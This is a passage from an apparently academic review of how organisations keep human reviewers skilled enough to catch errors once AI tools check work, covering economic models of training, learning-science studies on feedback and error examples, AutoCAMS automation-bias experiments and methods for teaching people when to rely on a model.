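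Detection recovers fairly quickly in the table because the organisation starts retraining at once and the training takes effect in the next period. In another example, Gan and Gan suppose that new training takes four periods to help and that people lose 10% of their skill in each period. If an organisation starts with a skill level of 1, that level falls to 0.729 by the fourth period, before any new training has helped. To keep the level at 1 or above throughout, the organisation must start with 1.372. Retraining that starts after a failure therefore cannot help people with the work they must check before it takes effect.

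The pattern of failures also affects when the organisation has reason to train, so two checkers that work 80% of the time may leave reviewers with different amounts of skill. If failures are rare but long, the organisation has less reason to train while the checker works and more reason once it has failed. If failures are short and scattered at random, its reasons for training are the same whether or not the checker is working.

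The result depends on the checker making extra skill less useful while it works. In the model, this always holds when reviewers may wrongly flag more than about 2.3% of sound work, but it may not hold under a stricter limit. If they may wrongly flag only 1%, they need strong evidence before they object, and a weak reviewer with a weak checker may seldom have enough. A better checker brings them closer to the evidence they need, so extra skill can become more useful and the organisation may choose to keep more of it. At the 1% limit, this can happen only where the reviewer and checker together detect between about 4% and 28% of errors. It cannot happen if the checker and an untrained reviewer already detect at least half of errors.

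Real tools may make expertise more valuable in ways the model leaves out. A checker that lists 30 suspicious passages without showing which are wrong is much more useful to a lawyer who can sort them than to one who can't. The model also assumes that reviewers use the checker's evidence well, so it leaves out automation bias.

### Who pays for practice

In those simulations, the organisation bears all the harm from the errors it misses. Real organisations often bear only part of it. When Gan and Gan reduced that share to 30%, the organisation with the intermediate checker kept a skill level of 0.57 instead of 2.46. It then detected 23% of errors instead of 50% when the checker first failed.

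Catalini and colleagues also expect firms to check too little, because other people suffer some of the harm from unchecked work and competitors can use the tools and safety knowledge that careful checking creates for free. They recommend liability and insurance rules that would make firms pay for more of the damage. *Theory Slop* replies that lawyers, doctors and engineers already risk their licences when they sign off on bad work. That is a real incentive, but it did not prevent Sullivan & Cromwell from filing its faulty motion.

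Employers also risk losing the people they train. According to Catalini and colleagues, apprentices traditionally paid for their training by accepting less than the market wage. If AI can do their work more cheaply, juniors produce little of value while they learn, and somebody has to pay for the training directly. Suppose a law firm pays an associate to review 500 practice drafts. Once she is skilled, other firms will want to hire her, so her employer must raise her salary or lose her. Much of the benefit goes to the associate or a competitor, so the firm has a reason to train her less than would be worthwhile for all of them together.

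The associate could pay for the practice herself, since she will earn more afterwards, but she may not have the money. Catalini and colleagues describe this as a shift from "learning while earning" to "paying to practice", and they treat simulated practice as a public good that governments should help fund. A firm might also prefer exercises built around its own systems and documents, because what she learns from them is worth less to a competitor.

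Keeping a reserve of skill costs more when trained reviewers leave. In the example where people lose 10% of their skill each period, suppose a tenth of the reviewers also leave each period and nobody replaces them. Only 81% of the skill then survives each period, so the organisation has to start with about 1.88 instead of 1.372.

Gan and Gan discuss two related models of why a firm might keep the skill anyway. *Managing the human fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) studies a firm that gives up some current output to keep its workers engaged, because engagement builds the skill it needs when AI fails. *The fallback as signal* (Bauer, 2026) shows that preserved skill, together with liability, can signal competence to customers who find it hard to judge an expert's work. A firm could then recover some of its training costs from customers, if they could tell which firms had kept the skill.

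### Better checkers and second checks

An employer might reasonably prefer to spend the training budget on a better checker or a second one. Gan and Gan largely agree, saying that an organisation may need little or no human reserve if another check still works when the first fails, or if it can safely delay the decision until help arrives. It could also accept more false alarms during a failure. If the organisation with the strongest checker flagged 20% of sound work instead of 5%, it would detect 50.6% of errors at the start of a failure instead of 21.5% without extra training, but somebody would have to deal with the additional false alarms.

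An organisation can buy a better checker and still pay to maintain skill. In the illustration, practice, training and missed errors together cost 1.203 per period with the intermediate checker and 0.701 with the strongest, excluding the price of the checker itself. Suppose the organisation must always be able to detect at least half of all errors without its checker. This requirement adds nothing to the cost with the intermediate checker, because the organisation already keeps enough skill to meet it. With the strongest checker it adds 0.106, for a total of 0.807. The organisation would therefore still be better off with the strongest checker if the extra price were less than 0.396 per period.

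A second check helps only to the extent that it catches what the first one misses. Suppose two checkers would each miss 10 of the same 100 errors when working alone. About one error gets past both if their mistakes are independent, but at least five do if the second checker cannot recognise five of the ten that the first missed. An organisation that assumes independence may then believe the second check has cut the number of missed errors from ten to one, when it has at best halved it.

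Catalini and colleagues expect this problem when AI checks AI, because systems with similar designs and training data tend to make similar mistakes. In their model, AI checking makes more work appear verified while the results drift further from what people wanted. They build in this result by assuming a large penalty for shared errors, and they do not estimate its size. The same penalty would not suit every automated check, because a program that looks up citations in a court database does not share a language model's tendency to invent them.

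An employer can measure how much a second check adds by running both checks on the same documents, containing known errors, and counting the errors that both miss. It can test human reviewers in the same way. A reviewer who finds only the errors that an automated checker has already found adds little while the checker works, but may be the employer's only check when the checker fails.

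## How practice could teach people to check

Both economic models assume that training can build checking skill, but neither describes what trainees would have to do. Psychologists have studied the likely components of such training for decades. Most of their experiments measured how well people remembered answers or applied a concept to a new problem. Few measured how well people detected faults in unfamiliar work, so the experiments are better evidence about how to design a practice environment than about whether one would succeed.

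### Attempts, feedback and the choice of cases

Suppose the associate has a practice draft and a partner's notes on its errors. She could read them side by side, or commit to a verdict before opening the notes. Kornell, Hays and Bjork tested a simple version of this choice in *Unsuccessful retrieval attempts enhance subsequent learning* (2009). They asked people questions nobody could answer, such as which treaty ended a fictional war, or had them guess which word went with "whale" (it was "mammal"). After excluding the rare correct guesses at the word pairs, they found that the failed attempts still helped people learn the answers.

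A study by Buçinca and colleagues (2021), cited in Trattner's *Verification Learning Theory* (2026), gives another reason to ask for the verdict first. It found that people relied less on an AI system's wrong answers if they had to judge for themselves before seeing them. This result concerns how people behaved while using the system and doesn't show that anyone learned to judge better.

Feedback has to come soon enough to be useful. Hays, Kornell and Bjork (2012), in *When and Why a Failed Test Potentiates the Effectiveness of Subsequent Study*, examined when a failed attempt helps. For material like the word pairs, the benefit seems to depend on seeing the answer immediately. A practice environment can give immediate feedback, whereas a junior lawyer may wait months to hear about a fault she missed.

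The content of the feedback also matters. In three experiments by Gajos and Mamykina (2022), which Trattner describes, people judged the nutrients in meals. They learned when they answered and then saw a correct explanation. When they instead saw an AI system's recommendation and explanation after answering, they learned no more than they did from finding out whether they were right. The associate's feedback should therefore point to the passage in the judgment that settles the question and come from somebody who has verified the answer.

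Spreading practice over time should help trainees retain what they learn. Trattner bases this expectation partly on a study of spacing by Cepeda and colleagues (2008). Trainees should remember more from practicing on ten drafts a week for five weeks than from practicing on 50 drafts in two days.

Trainees also need varied cases, because people often fail to use what they know. Gick and Holyoak (1983) found that people seldom notice without a prompt that a rule they have already learned applies to a new problem. An associate who has practised only on bankruptcy motions might miss the same kind of fault in an employment case. Rohrer (2012) reports that mixing several kinds of problem helps people learn which rule applies. If every fault in a session is a misquoted statute, the trainee gets no practice at this, because she knows what to look for before she starts.

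Trainers can make the important difference easier to see by pairing sound work with nearly identical faulty work. Experiments such as Durkin and Rittle-Johnson's (2012), which taught students about decimals, found that comparing incorrect examples with correct ones can improve understanding. This works especially well when prompts direct learners to the critical features, as Dickey, Mertzanidis and Psomas note in *Is Solving Better Than Evaluating GenAI Solutions?* (2026). Holmes et al. also see a need for such prompts. For the associate, a pair could be two versions of a paragraph that cite the same judgment. One version reports what the court decided, and the other presents a passing remark as the decision. Both are written in the same style, so she has to read the judgment to know which to reject.

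### Tasks that trainees can answer by copying

A trainee who works alongside an automated checker can repeat its verdict without attempting the check. Trattner's Verification Learning Theory, a preprint from October 2026, concerns how much people learn in that situation. It has no peer review or supporting data from learners, and it applies only to practice in which people receive a correct explanation from another source after every answer.

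Trattner illustrates this with the claim that a sports drink improves the performance of adults who seldom exercise. The only evidence is a trial in trained athletes, which doesn't show whether the drink helps people who seldom exercise, so the right response is to withhold judgment. If an AI assistant has correctly reported that the evidence is insufficient and the exercise asks only for a verdict, a trainee can copy the assistant's answer without reading about the trial. Trattner calls such a task copyable.

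The exercise could instead ask which change to the trial would alter the right response, assuming that its findings stayed the same:

- the researchers ran it in adults who do not exercise regularly;
- they ran it in younger trained athletes;
- it lasted ten weeks instead of eight;
- they measured performance on a cycling test instead of a running test.

Only the first change would make the evidence support the claim. The trainee cannot identify that change just by knowing that the evidence is insufficient. She has to ask whether the people in the trial are the people the claim is about. Trattner calls this a check-requiring task.

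A legal trainer could do the same with the misused case by asking the associate how the judgment would have to differ to support the draft's argument. A citation checker's report that the case exists would not help the associate answer.

### Errors and required checks as substitutes

With a copyable task, whether trainees check depends partly on how reliable they think the assistant is. Trattner models that belief as follows:

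perceived reliability = (κρ₀ + m) / (κ + n)

- ρ₀ is the reliability that the trainer states at the start.
- κ is the weight a trainee gives to that statement, measured in verdicts.
- n is the number of verdicts she has seen so far.
- m is the number of those that proved right.

Suppose the trainer says that the assistant is right 80% of the time, and the trainee gives this as much weight as ten verdicts. If the next twenty verdicts all prove right, perceived reliability rises to (8 + 20) / 30, or about 0.93. If only sixteen prove right, it stays at (8 + 16) / 30, or 0.80. A warning therefore has less effect over time when trainees never see the errors it describes. Its effect fades faster if they gave it little weight at first. If they gave it the weight of only two verdicts (κ = 2), twenty correct verdicts would raise perceived reliability to 0.98.

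In the model, trainees check less when the output seems more reliable, when checking takes more effort, or when they lack confidence in their own judgment. A task that requires checking removes the choice of whether to check, because nobody can answer it in earnest without attempting the check.

The most contestable assumption is that a check teaches the same amount whatever prompted it. A check still teaches the trainee if she gets the answer wrong, because the explanation then corrects her. Reading the explanation without having checked teaches much less. If all this is right, errors in the assistant's verdicts help only by making trainees check more often. The errors would add nothing to a task that already makes trainees check every time, so trainers could use either the errors or such a task to get people to check.

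Trattner's simulations suggest that letting the assistant make errors would improve accuracy less than setting a task that requires checking. The simulated trainees checked 16% of claims when they believed the assistant was always right, 40% when they were told it sometimes erred but never saw it do so, 57% when it did err, and 100% when the task required checking. In a simulated test 90 days later, trainees who had done the task that required checking were 5.8 percentage points more accurate than those who had practiced with the always-right assistant and could copy its answers. The gain was 3.6 points for practice with an assistant that erred and 2.4 points for the warning alone. These figures are medians over 1,000 sets of parameter values from ranges that Trattner chose. They depend on his assumptions, and real trainees may not learn this way.

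The substitution applies only to errors in the assistant's verdicts, so the associate would still need faulty drafts to practise on. But if every exercise required her to examine the judgment, her trainers would not have to give her a citation checker that misled her.

Tasks that require a check also have drawbacks. Someone with expertise has to write them, and the trainee can tell from the question that something about the evidence matters. At work, she gets no such question. Trattner acknowledges that his model does not explain how people recognize which rule an unfamiliar claim calls for. A trainee might answer every such question correctly and then miss the same fault in a real motion, so she would also need practice on whole drafts without hints.

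### Rival accounts and how to separate them

Besides prompting a check, doubt about the assistant might lead a trainee to examine the evidence more thoroughly, or to remember a correction better because it surprised her. If so, the assistant's errors would be useful even in exercises that already require a check. Trattner compares his theory with this account and several simpler ones, and the table shows whether each predicts better unaided judgment months later. "Warning" means telling trainees that the assistant sometimes errs when in fact it never does.

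| What teaches people to judge | Requiring a check | Warning, copyable task | Warning, check required | Real errors, check required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks, whatever prompts them (Trattner) | Gain | Gain | None | None |
| Checks, and more so when people are in doubt | Gain | Gain | Small gain | Small gain |
| Only seeing errors corrected | None | None | None | Gain |
| Demanding tasks and errors, separately | Gain | None | None | Gain |
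| Only demanding tasks | Gain | None | None | None |
| Explanations, as much as checks | None | None | None | None |

Extra effort of any kind might also help. To test this, Trattner proposes adding a copyable task that takes as long as the one that requires checking. Or trainees who encounter errors might simply become warier and object more often, like the trainee in the first section who caught 80% of errors but flagged 40% of sound work. In the simulations, a moderate increase in caution raised accuracy on unsupported and contradicted claims by 4.3 points each and lowered it on supported claims by 9.8. On a test that contained only faulty work, this would have looked like learning.

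Trattner's main proposed experiment has four groups, all practising with an assistant that is always right. Two groups are told this, and two are told that it errs at a stated rate. In each pair, one group gets tasks that can be completed by copying the assistant, and the other gets tasks that require checking. Everyone sees the same verdicts and explanations. Months later, they judge claims on new topics without the assistant. Trattner predicts that the warning about errors will help people who could copy and make no difference to the others. If doubt also deepens learning, the warning should help people given either kind of task.

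The first half of that prediction is risky, since warning people about automated aids has protected them less than letting them experience a failure. The second half is hard to test because the difference between the accounts may be tiny. Even when Trattner assumed that doubt doubled what people learned from each check and explanation, the warning added only about 0.9 points once a check was required. Showing that any difference is smaller than 2 points would take about 530 people in each group, and smaller than 1 point would take about 2,100.

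A trainer has little reason to care about a difference that small. Whether requiring a check helps at all matters much more, and the accounts contradict each other on that question. Trattner also suggests adding a group that practises without any verdict from the assistant, which would show whether trainees benefit from having the assistant there.

### Whether people must produce work before they can review it

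In all these exercises, trainees judge work they did not produce. Apprentices learned to review by producing work themselves, which showed them where mistakes were likely. Somebody who has worked out her own answer can also compare it with the machine's. Schwartz and colleagues (2011), cited in Wong's *Deliberate Erring Improves Far Transfer of Learning More Than Errorless Elaboration* (2023), found that learners who devised their own solutions transferred what they had learned to unrelated topics better than learners who read and practised solutions they were given.

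Wong compared making errors with finding them. Undergraduates studied short scientific texts, on vaccines for example. In one condition, they deliberately wrote conceptually wrong statements and then corrected them. In another, they wrote correct elaborations, and also found and corrected other students' errors. They then had to apply the ideas to a distant subject, such as forest management, and did better after making the errors themselves. They did not predict this advantage, or recognize it even after the test, so trainees' opinions of an exercise may be a poor guide to its value.

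Wong's three experiments, with 120 students in total, suggest that finding planted errors may not teach a subject well. But they measured how well students could apply concepts, not whether practice at finding errors made students better at finding them.

There is also a good case for having people practise reviewing from the start. Novices learn well from worked examples, which are problems shown with complete solutions, and they learn most when they explain the steps to themselves. Chi and colleagues (1989) studied this self-explanation. Practice transfers best when it demands the same kind of thinking as the eventual task, as Morris, Bransford and Franks (1977) found for memory, so a person who will spend her career reviewing should practise reviewing. She can also cover many more cases, because checking one paragraph against a judgment takes far less time than drafting a motion.

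People may not need to make the mistakes themselves, either. Hartmann, van Gog and Rummel (2022), in *Productive versus vicarious failure*, had some students attempt a problem before a lesson and showed others a fellow student's attempts. The two activities prepared students equally well for the lesson. Wong's result was different, but so was the task, and neither experiment measured fault detection.

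Learning from other people's errors has had a small benefit on average. *A Framework for Learning From Erroneous Examples and Meta-Analysis of Empirical Research* (2025) combines 177 results from 42 papers that compared faulty examples with correct ones or with problem-solving. The average advantage was 0.136 standard deviations, enough to move a typical learner from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. It was larger when learners were given an explanation of the error or asked to explain it themselves. A separate review of 40 studies, summarised in UMPI's *Wrong answers, right learning*, found that the benefit also depended on the complexity of the task and on what learners already knew. Adding errors to practice material will therefore probably not help much unless trainees know enough to understand what is wrong.

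Dickey and colleagues made the most direct comparison of producing answers with reviewing them, in a study of 220 students in a university algorithms course. Each of six homework assignments had three ordinary problems and a harder fourth. For the first three assignments, one group solved the fourth problem themselves, while the other had ChatGPT solve it and then graded the answer, explaining any errors. The groups swapped roles for the last three.

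The midterm exam is the clearest test, because by the final exam both groups had done both kinds of exercise. The students who had graded ChatGPT's answers averaged 60.7 out of 101, and those who had solved the problems averaged 61.8. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 4.8 points worse for the graders to 2.6 points better. One midterm question called for the same reasoning as an earlier homework problem, but most students in both groups scored zero on it, so it shows little about transfer.

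This is somewhat reassuring for anyone who fears that reviewing displaces learning, because the exam asked students to produce solutions, which the graders had practised slightly less. But every student solved three of the four problems on each assignment, so the study does not show what happens to people who only review. It also does not show whether grading made students better at finding errors, because the exams did not test that. Dickey and colleagues chose problems that ChatGPT consistently got wrong, so a student could learn to expect a fault every time, which would be a bad habit in a reviewer who mostly sees sound work.

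Requiring juniors to produce work first may achieve less than it used to if they produce it with AI. *Knowledge Markers* (2026) describes an experiment in which Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2023) gave novice programmers an AI code generator. The novices completed more tasks and did no worse on later tasks without it. But Trattner also cites Bastani and colleagues (2025), who studied mathematics practice in high schools. Pupils who could ask a chatbot for anything while practising later got lower exam marks than pupils who had practised without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. How learners use AI may explain some of the difference in results. *Educating the Agentic Engineer* (2026) describes some novices who use generated code to help them understand a problem and others who come to depend on it. Struggling students often overestimate how well they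 did.

None of these studies tests whether people who learned to produce work first are better at finding faults in new work than people who reviewed from the start. Until one does, the safer course is to include a little production in review practice. The associate could write one sentence on what the court decided before reading the draft's account of the case. She could also plant a fault in a sound draft for a colleague to find, and then write the correction. That exercise borrows from Wong's experiments, although nobody has shown that it improves detection.

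## Laboratory experiments that expose trainees to automation failures

People who know how to check work may still not do it when a usually reliable tool has already supplied an answer. Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology studied this in a series of experiments published between 2006 and 2012. They taught people to diagnose faults by hand, gave them an automated aid and then made the aid fail. Some participants had seen it fail before, while others had only heard that it might. The experiments measured how well people detected new failures in a simulation, usually on the same day, but none measured performance at work.

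### A simulation that records checking

AutoCAMS is a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. Five subsystems automatically keep oxygen, cabin pressure and other conditions within set ranges until a fault occurs, such as a leaking valve or failed sensor. The operator then has to find the cause, order the right repair and keep conditions stable during the 60-second repair. If the operator orders the wrong repair, the fault remains.

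When an automated aid called AFIRA detects a fault, it raises an alarm and names the cause. Some versions also list the steps to take, or carry them out once the operator agrees. AFIRA can fail to raise an alarm during a fault (a miss), which can lead to an omission error, or name the wrong cause (a false diagnosis), which can lead to a commission error.

Operators can work out the cause of a fault without AFIRA, from tank levels, gas flows and graphs of recent readings. Each of these is hidden until the operator clicks on it, and disappears again after ten seconds. The computer logs every click, so the researchers know what an operator looked at before deciding. Clicks made when there is no alarm show how closely the operator watches for faults that AFIRA might miss. After an alarm, the researchers compare the clicks with a list of the readings that would confirm or refute the diagnosis.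 An operator who opens three of four such readings scores 0.75. A law firm could keep a similar record of which judgments an associate opened before approving a draft.

Operators can't give checking their full attention because they also have to write down the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appears at unpredictable times.

### Seeing failures compared with hearing about them

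Bahner, Hueper and Manzey (2008) tested 24 people. During training, some of them saw AFIRA give false diagnoses, while the others only received a warning that it could fail. Those who had seen it fail checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly. The effect on commission errors is less clear. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) report that 21% of participants in that experiment followed a wrong diagnosis, which would be five people. With so few people making the error, the experiment could show a benefit from the training only if almost all of them had only received the warning.

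Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), used misses instead of false diagnoses. Their 24 engineering students first learned to find and manage faults by hand in a four-hour session. On another day they trained with AFIRA, after being told that it could fail and that they should cross-check it. AFIRA missed two of the ten faults in this training for half of the students and detected all ten for the rest. So that the students would notice the misses, the researchers had them record every fault and gave them feedback on their records after each 20-minute unit. The treatment was close to what a practice environment offers because it combined failures with feedback that revealed them.

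In the test, which followed in the same session, AFIRA handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Among the students who had only received the warning, 80% did not respond before conditions became extremely critical, compared with 18.2% of those who had experienced misses in training.

These percentages correspond to eight of ten students in the group that only received the warning and two of eleven in the other group. The warning-only group should have had 12 students after the researchers excluded one for ignoring instructions, so its percentage seems to omit two, and the paper doesn't explain why. Even if both had noticed the fault, the group's error rate would have been 67%, so their omission cannot account for the difference between the groups.

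AFIRA missed another fault soon afterwards. This time only 22.2% of the students who had received just the warning overlooked it, compared with 18.2% of the others. The warning-only group had apparently learned about as much from one miss during the test as the other group had from two misses in training.

Training therefore made a difference only to the first failure. That could still justify it, because the first misused case that an associate's citation checker misses may reach the judge. The associate may also learn from that mistake more slowly than the students did, since an undetected fault in AutoCAMS soon pushes the readings far out of range.

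Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), ran a larger experiment on false diagnoses with 88 engineering students. AFIRA worked perfectly while the students practised with it. When the test session began, it gave half of them a false diagnosis for the very first fault. All the students then saw either five or 20 correct diagnoses before AFIRA gave a false one at the end of the session. This is how many followed that last diagnosis:

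| Correct diagnoses beforehand | No earlier failure | Earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 6 of 22 (27.3%) | 0 of 22 |
| Twenty | 3 of 22 (13.6%) | 2 of 22 (9.1%) |
| Both groups together | 9 of 44 (20.4%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

The overall difference is large, but it is based on only 11 errors. One more error among the students who had experienced an earlier failure would have made it statistically insignificant at the 5% level. Nearly all of the difference comes from the students who saw only five correct diagnoses. After 20 correct diagnoses, which took about two hours, the error was made by three students who had not experienced an earlier failure and two who had. The error counts therefore can't establish whether the protection lasts even a few hours.

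The results for checking are more encouraging. Over those two hours, students who had seen AFIRA fail opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify its correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for the others, and the researchers found no sign that the gap closed. The students' trust in AFIRA recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses, but they kept checking. Under Trattner's model, in which people check only according to how reliable an aid seems, their checking should have declined as their trust returned.

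The early failure happened in the test session, so Reichenbach and colleagues showed the effect that recent experience of a failure can have, which is not quite the same as the effect of a training course. The second experiment that Manzey and colleagues published in 2012 is based on the same 88 students, so it isn't independent confirmation.

All the students in these two experiments received a warning, including those who saw AFIRA fail. The comparisons therefore show that a warning together with a failure worked better than a warning alone, not that warnings are useless.

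### Protection against one kind of failure

The students who experienced misses in training learned not to rely on AFIRA to raise an alarm. When there was no alarm, they opened about 19 readings a minute, compared with 14 for the other students. But they were no more careful about its diagnoses, and both groups opened about 60% of the readings needed to verify them.

The distrust had spread little by the last fault of the test. AFIRA raised the alarm but named the wrong cause, and 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. Most students accepted the diagnosis even though AFIRA had already missed two faults during the test.

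Bahner and colleagues compare this result with a conference paper by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper (2006), in which participants saw false diagnoses in training. Those participants later checked diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch the system more closely while AFIRA was silent. The second finding came from an exploratory analysis, and neither experiment directly compared the effects of misses and false diagnoses. Still, the two results fit together well, because in both experiments people became more careful about whichever function they had seen fail.

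The students responded sensibly, because AFIRA's diagnoses had all been correct in training and its misses gave little reason to doubt them. Bahner and colleagues consider distrust this specific desirable, because people should not stop using a reliable function when another one fails. They conclude that training should include failures of every function that matters.

Separate functions are harder to identify in a language model. An alarm and a diagnosis are visibly different, whereas the citations in a draft and its descriptions of the cases come from the same model in the same paragraph. A reviewer who finds errors in one might therefore be more likely to doubt the other. If not, an associate who had practised only on invented citations would become better at confirming that cases exist but no better at reading them to check the draft's descriptions. The AutoCAMS experiments can't show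 which would happen, but they are a good reason for trainers to include both kinds of error.

Omission and commission errors also seemed unrelated within individuals. Students who overlooked a fault the automation had missed were no more likely than others to accept the false diagnosis. With only 23 students, Bahner and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate relationship. An employer assessing reviewers' resistance to both kinds of error should still test both, since a good score on one may be weak evidence of a good score on the other.

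### Looking without seeing

In the experiment on misses, many students who accepted the false diagnosis had skipped evidence against it, but about a fifth had opened every reading that could have shown it was wrong. Those who accepted it had also checked less for earlier faults, opening 49% of the relevant readings, compared with 89% for those who rejected it.

To find out how this happens, Reichenbach and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as a student accepted or rejected the last diagnosis, and asked what the student had seen. Of the 11 students who accepted it, six had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what the readings had shown. Three said that the flow of nitrogen had been normal when it had been much too low. The flow would have been normal if AFIRA's diagnosis had been correct. The fifth student remembered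 the contradictory readings accurately but could give no clear reason for following AFIRA anyway.

Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, all but four could recall all the readings they had checked. The researchers concluded that some people look at the evidence without taking it in. Faulty memory is another possible explanation. A student could have read the nitrogen flow correctly, accepted the diagnosis for some other reason and later misremembered the reading as one that fitted it.

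The first experiment in the 2012 article provides evidence that doesn't depend on memory. Manzey and colleagues gave 42 engineering students one of three versions of AFIRA, which diagnosed 18 faults correctly before it gave a false diagnosis. Eighteen students followed the false diagnosis, and 11 of them had opened all the necessary readings. Before the false diagnosis, these 18 students had spent as long on each reading as everyone else. When the readings contradicted AFIRA, the students who noticed spent more time on each one, while those who didn't notice continued at their usual pace.

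The unchanged pace suggests that these students never noticed a contradiction, since puzzling over one takes time. They probably did not lack the necessary knowledge. They had passed a test on how to identify the faults, and 13 of the 14 students in another group, who worked without AFIRA, diagnosed the same fault correctly.

While AFIRA was working, these students and the others who used it opened 93.5% of the readings they needed. They saved some effort over time, mainly by skipping readings that were useful but not necessary. A supervisor who looked only at the click records would have thought the students diligent.

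If the record shows that the associate never opened a judgment, she did not check it. She may also have failed to check the judgments she did open, since she could open the right page, recognise the name of the case and move on.

Experience of failures may make people read more attentively, or it may only make them open more readings. If it only makes them open more, it won't prevent errors by people who already open every reading. Reichenbach and colleagues do not report how many of the five students who had looked at everything had seen AFIRA fail earlier, which would help distinguish these possibilities.

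### Whether training can prevent automation bias

These results seem to conflict with *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concludes that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. The apparent conflict is odd because Manzey co-wrote that review and worked on all of these experiments.

The findings on instructions do not conflict. Every student in the experiment on misses was told that AFIRA could fail and that cross-checking was necessary, but most who received only this warning overlooked the first miss.

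Whether the review rules out this kind of training depends largely on what "prevent" means. Experience of failures reduced errors without eliminating them. Two of the 11 students who had trained with misses overlooked the first miss in the test, and the training gave no protection against a false diagnosis. An employer could accept that no course makes reviewers immune to automation bias and still think it worthwhile to reduce particular errors. In their 2012 article, Manzey and colleagues cite the review when they suggest using experience of failures in operator training, so Manzey, at least, evidently did not think the review ruled this out.

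Some of the conflict remains. The review attributes complacency and automation bias largely to how people distribute their attention. Seeing an aid fail can change what reviewers believe about it, but a reviewer with too much to do may believe the aid is unreliable and still read its output inattentively. If attention is the main problem, a lighter workload might help more than another training session, but none of these experiments varied the workload to test this. The review also found automation bias in teams, so adding a second reviewer using the same aid isn't a dependable remedy.

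The experiments support only the claim that people who can already find a fault are more likely to look for it soon after they have seen an aid make the same kind of mistake. Whether this effect lasts for months is unknown.

### People who already knew how to find the faults

All the students in the three experiments described in detail here had learned to diagnose faults by hand before they used AFIRA. Reichenbach and colleagues required their students to pass a 45-minute practical test before taking part. The experiments therefore tested whether people used a skill they already had. Seeing a false diagnosis can convince a student to open the nitrogen reading, but it doesn't teach what a low nitrogen flow means.

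A junior reviewer may lack that knowledge. If an associate can't tell a court's decision from a passing remark, discovering that her drafting tool makes mistakes will make her more suspicious but not more accurate, and she might object to sound passages. The published results don't show whether the students who had seen failures rejected more of AFIRA's correct diagnoses, so nobody can calculate a d′ for them. The evidence therefore better supports using experience of failures to reduce complacency than to build verification skill in beginners.

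The experiments were also too short to show what happens when people use an aid for years. In the first experiment of 2012, students worked with AFIRA for three 40-minute blocks and then went back to diagnosing faults by hand. They were as accurate as before and somewhat faster, probably because they had practised. This suggests that two hours of assistance did not weaken their manual skills. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that they had to compress effects that take months or years to develop at work into a few hours in the laboratory.

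The participants were paid students who knew they were in an experiment, and their mistakes harmed nobody. AFIRA also failed more often than a good commercial tool would. In the training with misses, it missed one fault in five. A reviewer whose checker misses one error in a thousand may do hundreds of reviews between failures, but the longest run of correct diagnoses in these experiments was 20.

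All the experiments also came from one research group and used one simulation, so independent replications with other tasks would add a lot. The most useful would involve AI assistants, because AutoCAMS makes checking unusually easy. Most of AFIRA's diagnoses can be verified with two to four readings, and in the critical tests those readings clearly contradicted the diagnosis. A law associate may need half an hour to establish whether a judgment supports a single statement in a motion. Even if experience of failures made her as willing to check as the students were, she would still have to choose which statements to spend that time on. The students got no practice at this kind of choice, because the researchers scheduled AFIRA's failures in advance, in no pattern that a student could learn.

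## Experiments that teach people where a particular model errs

Unlike AFIRA, a real model may be reliable on some kinds of cases and poor on others. Onboarding teaches people a particular model's strengths and weaknesses before it is deployed. A trainer first finds groups of similar cases where the model does better or worse than the person. The trainee works through examples from these groups, decides each time whether to rely on the model, sees whether their own answer or the model's was right, and takes away a rule. If the associate's drafting tool described bankruptcy judgments accurately but often misstated employment ones, onboarding would teach her to check the employment passages first.

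### Choosing examples that reveal a pattern

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, turned this idea into an algorithm. They assume that people judge a new case by recalling similar ones. A trainee starts with a habit, such as using the model whenever she feels unsure. Each teaching example replaces that habit for cases that resemble it closely enough, and she keeps it for all other cases. If a new case resembles several examples, she does what the majority of them indicate, giving more weight to the more similar ones.

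The algorithm needs cases with known answers and an estimate of how often the trainee and the model get each one wrong. It picks teaching examples one at a time, along with how widely the trainee should apply each, and always makes the choice that would most reduce the trainee's errors. Mozannar and colleagues prove that this method achieves at least 63% of the reduction possible with the best set of examples. The proof assumes that trainees never apply an example to a case that calls for the opposite decision.

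Each example has four steps:

1. The trainee answers a question or lets the model answer it.
2. She sees the correct answer, the model's answer and which of the two choices was better.
3. She compares two contrasting cases that show where the region ends, and sees words that are typical of it.
4. She writes down a rule for the region, which she can reread later.

The researchers tested the method on questions about Wikipedia passages, with 50 crowd workers in each of three conditions. They had found only "few and small regions" of error in a real model, so they simulated one that was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. After nine examples, 25 of the 50 people taught with the algorithm had identified the pattern. Another 14 wrote rules that were too broad, too narrow or about the wrong feature, such as "AI is good at people" when it was good at musicians. The remaining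 11 wrote something irrelevant.

On 15 new questions without feedback, the taught group scored 58.2 out of 100 for how closely their answers matched the correct ones, and an untaught group scored 57.6. The untaught group had an advantage, because only they could see the model's answer before deciding whether to use it. Within the taught group, people who had written accurate rules scored 62.8, and the rest scored 53.5. The rules may not have caused that gap, since careful workers would probably both write better rules and answer more questions correctly.

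The algorithm also depends on knowing the trainee's own weaknesses. Simulated trainees were 16.7 percentage points short of the best possible accuracy without any teaching, 13.5 points short when the algorithm taught them without this information, and 6.4 points short when it had the information. Giving everyone at a law firm the same course could therefore lose much of the benefit.

### Describing the regions in words

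Half of the trainees could not name a perfectly regular pattern, so Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) had software name it for them in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*. Their program, IntegrAI, uses records of how people perform alone and when they choose to rely on the model. It searches for regions where a different choice about relying on the model would reduce errors. A language model then describes each region by comparing cases inside it with cases outside.

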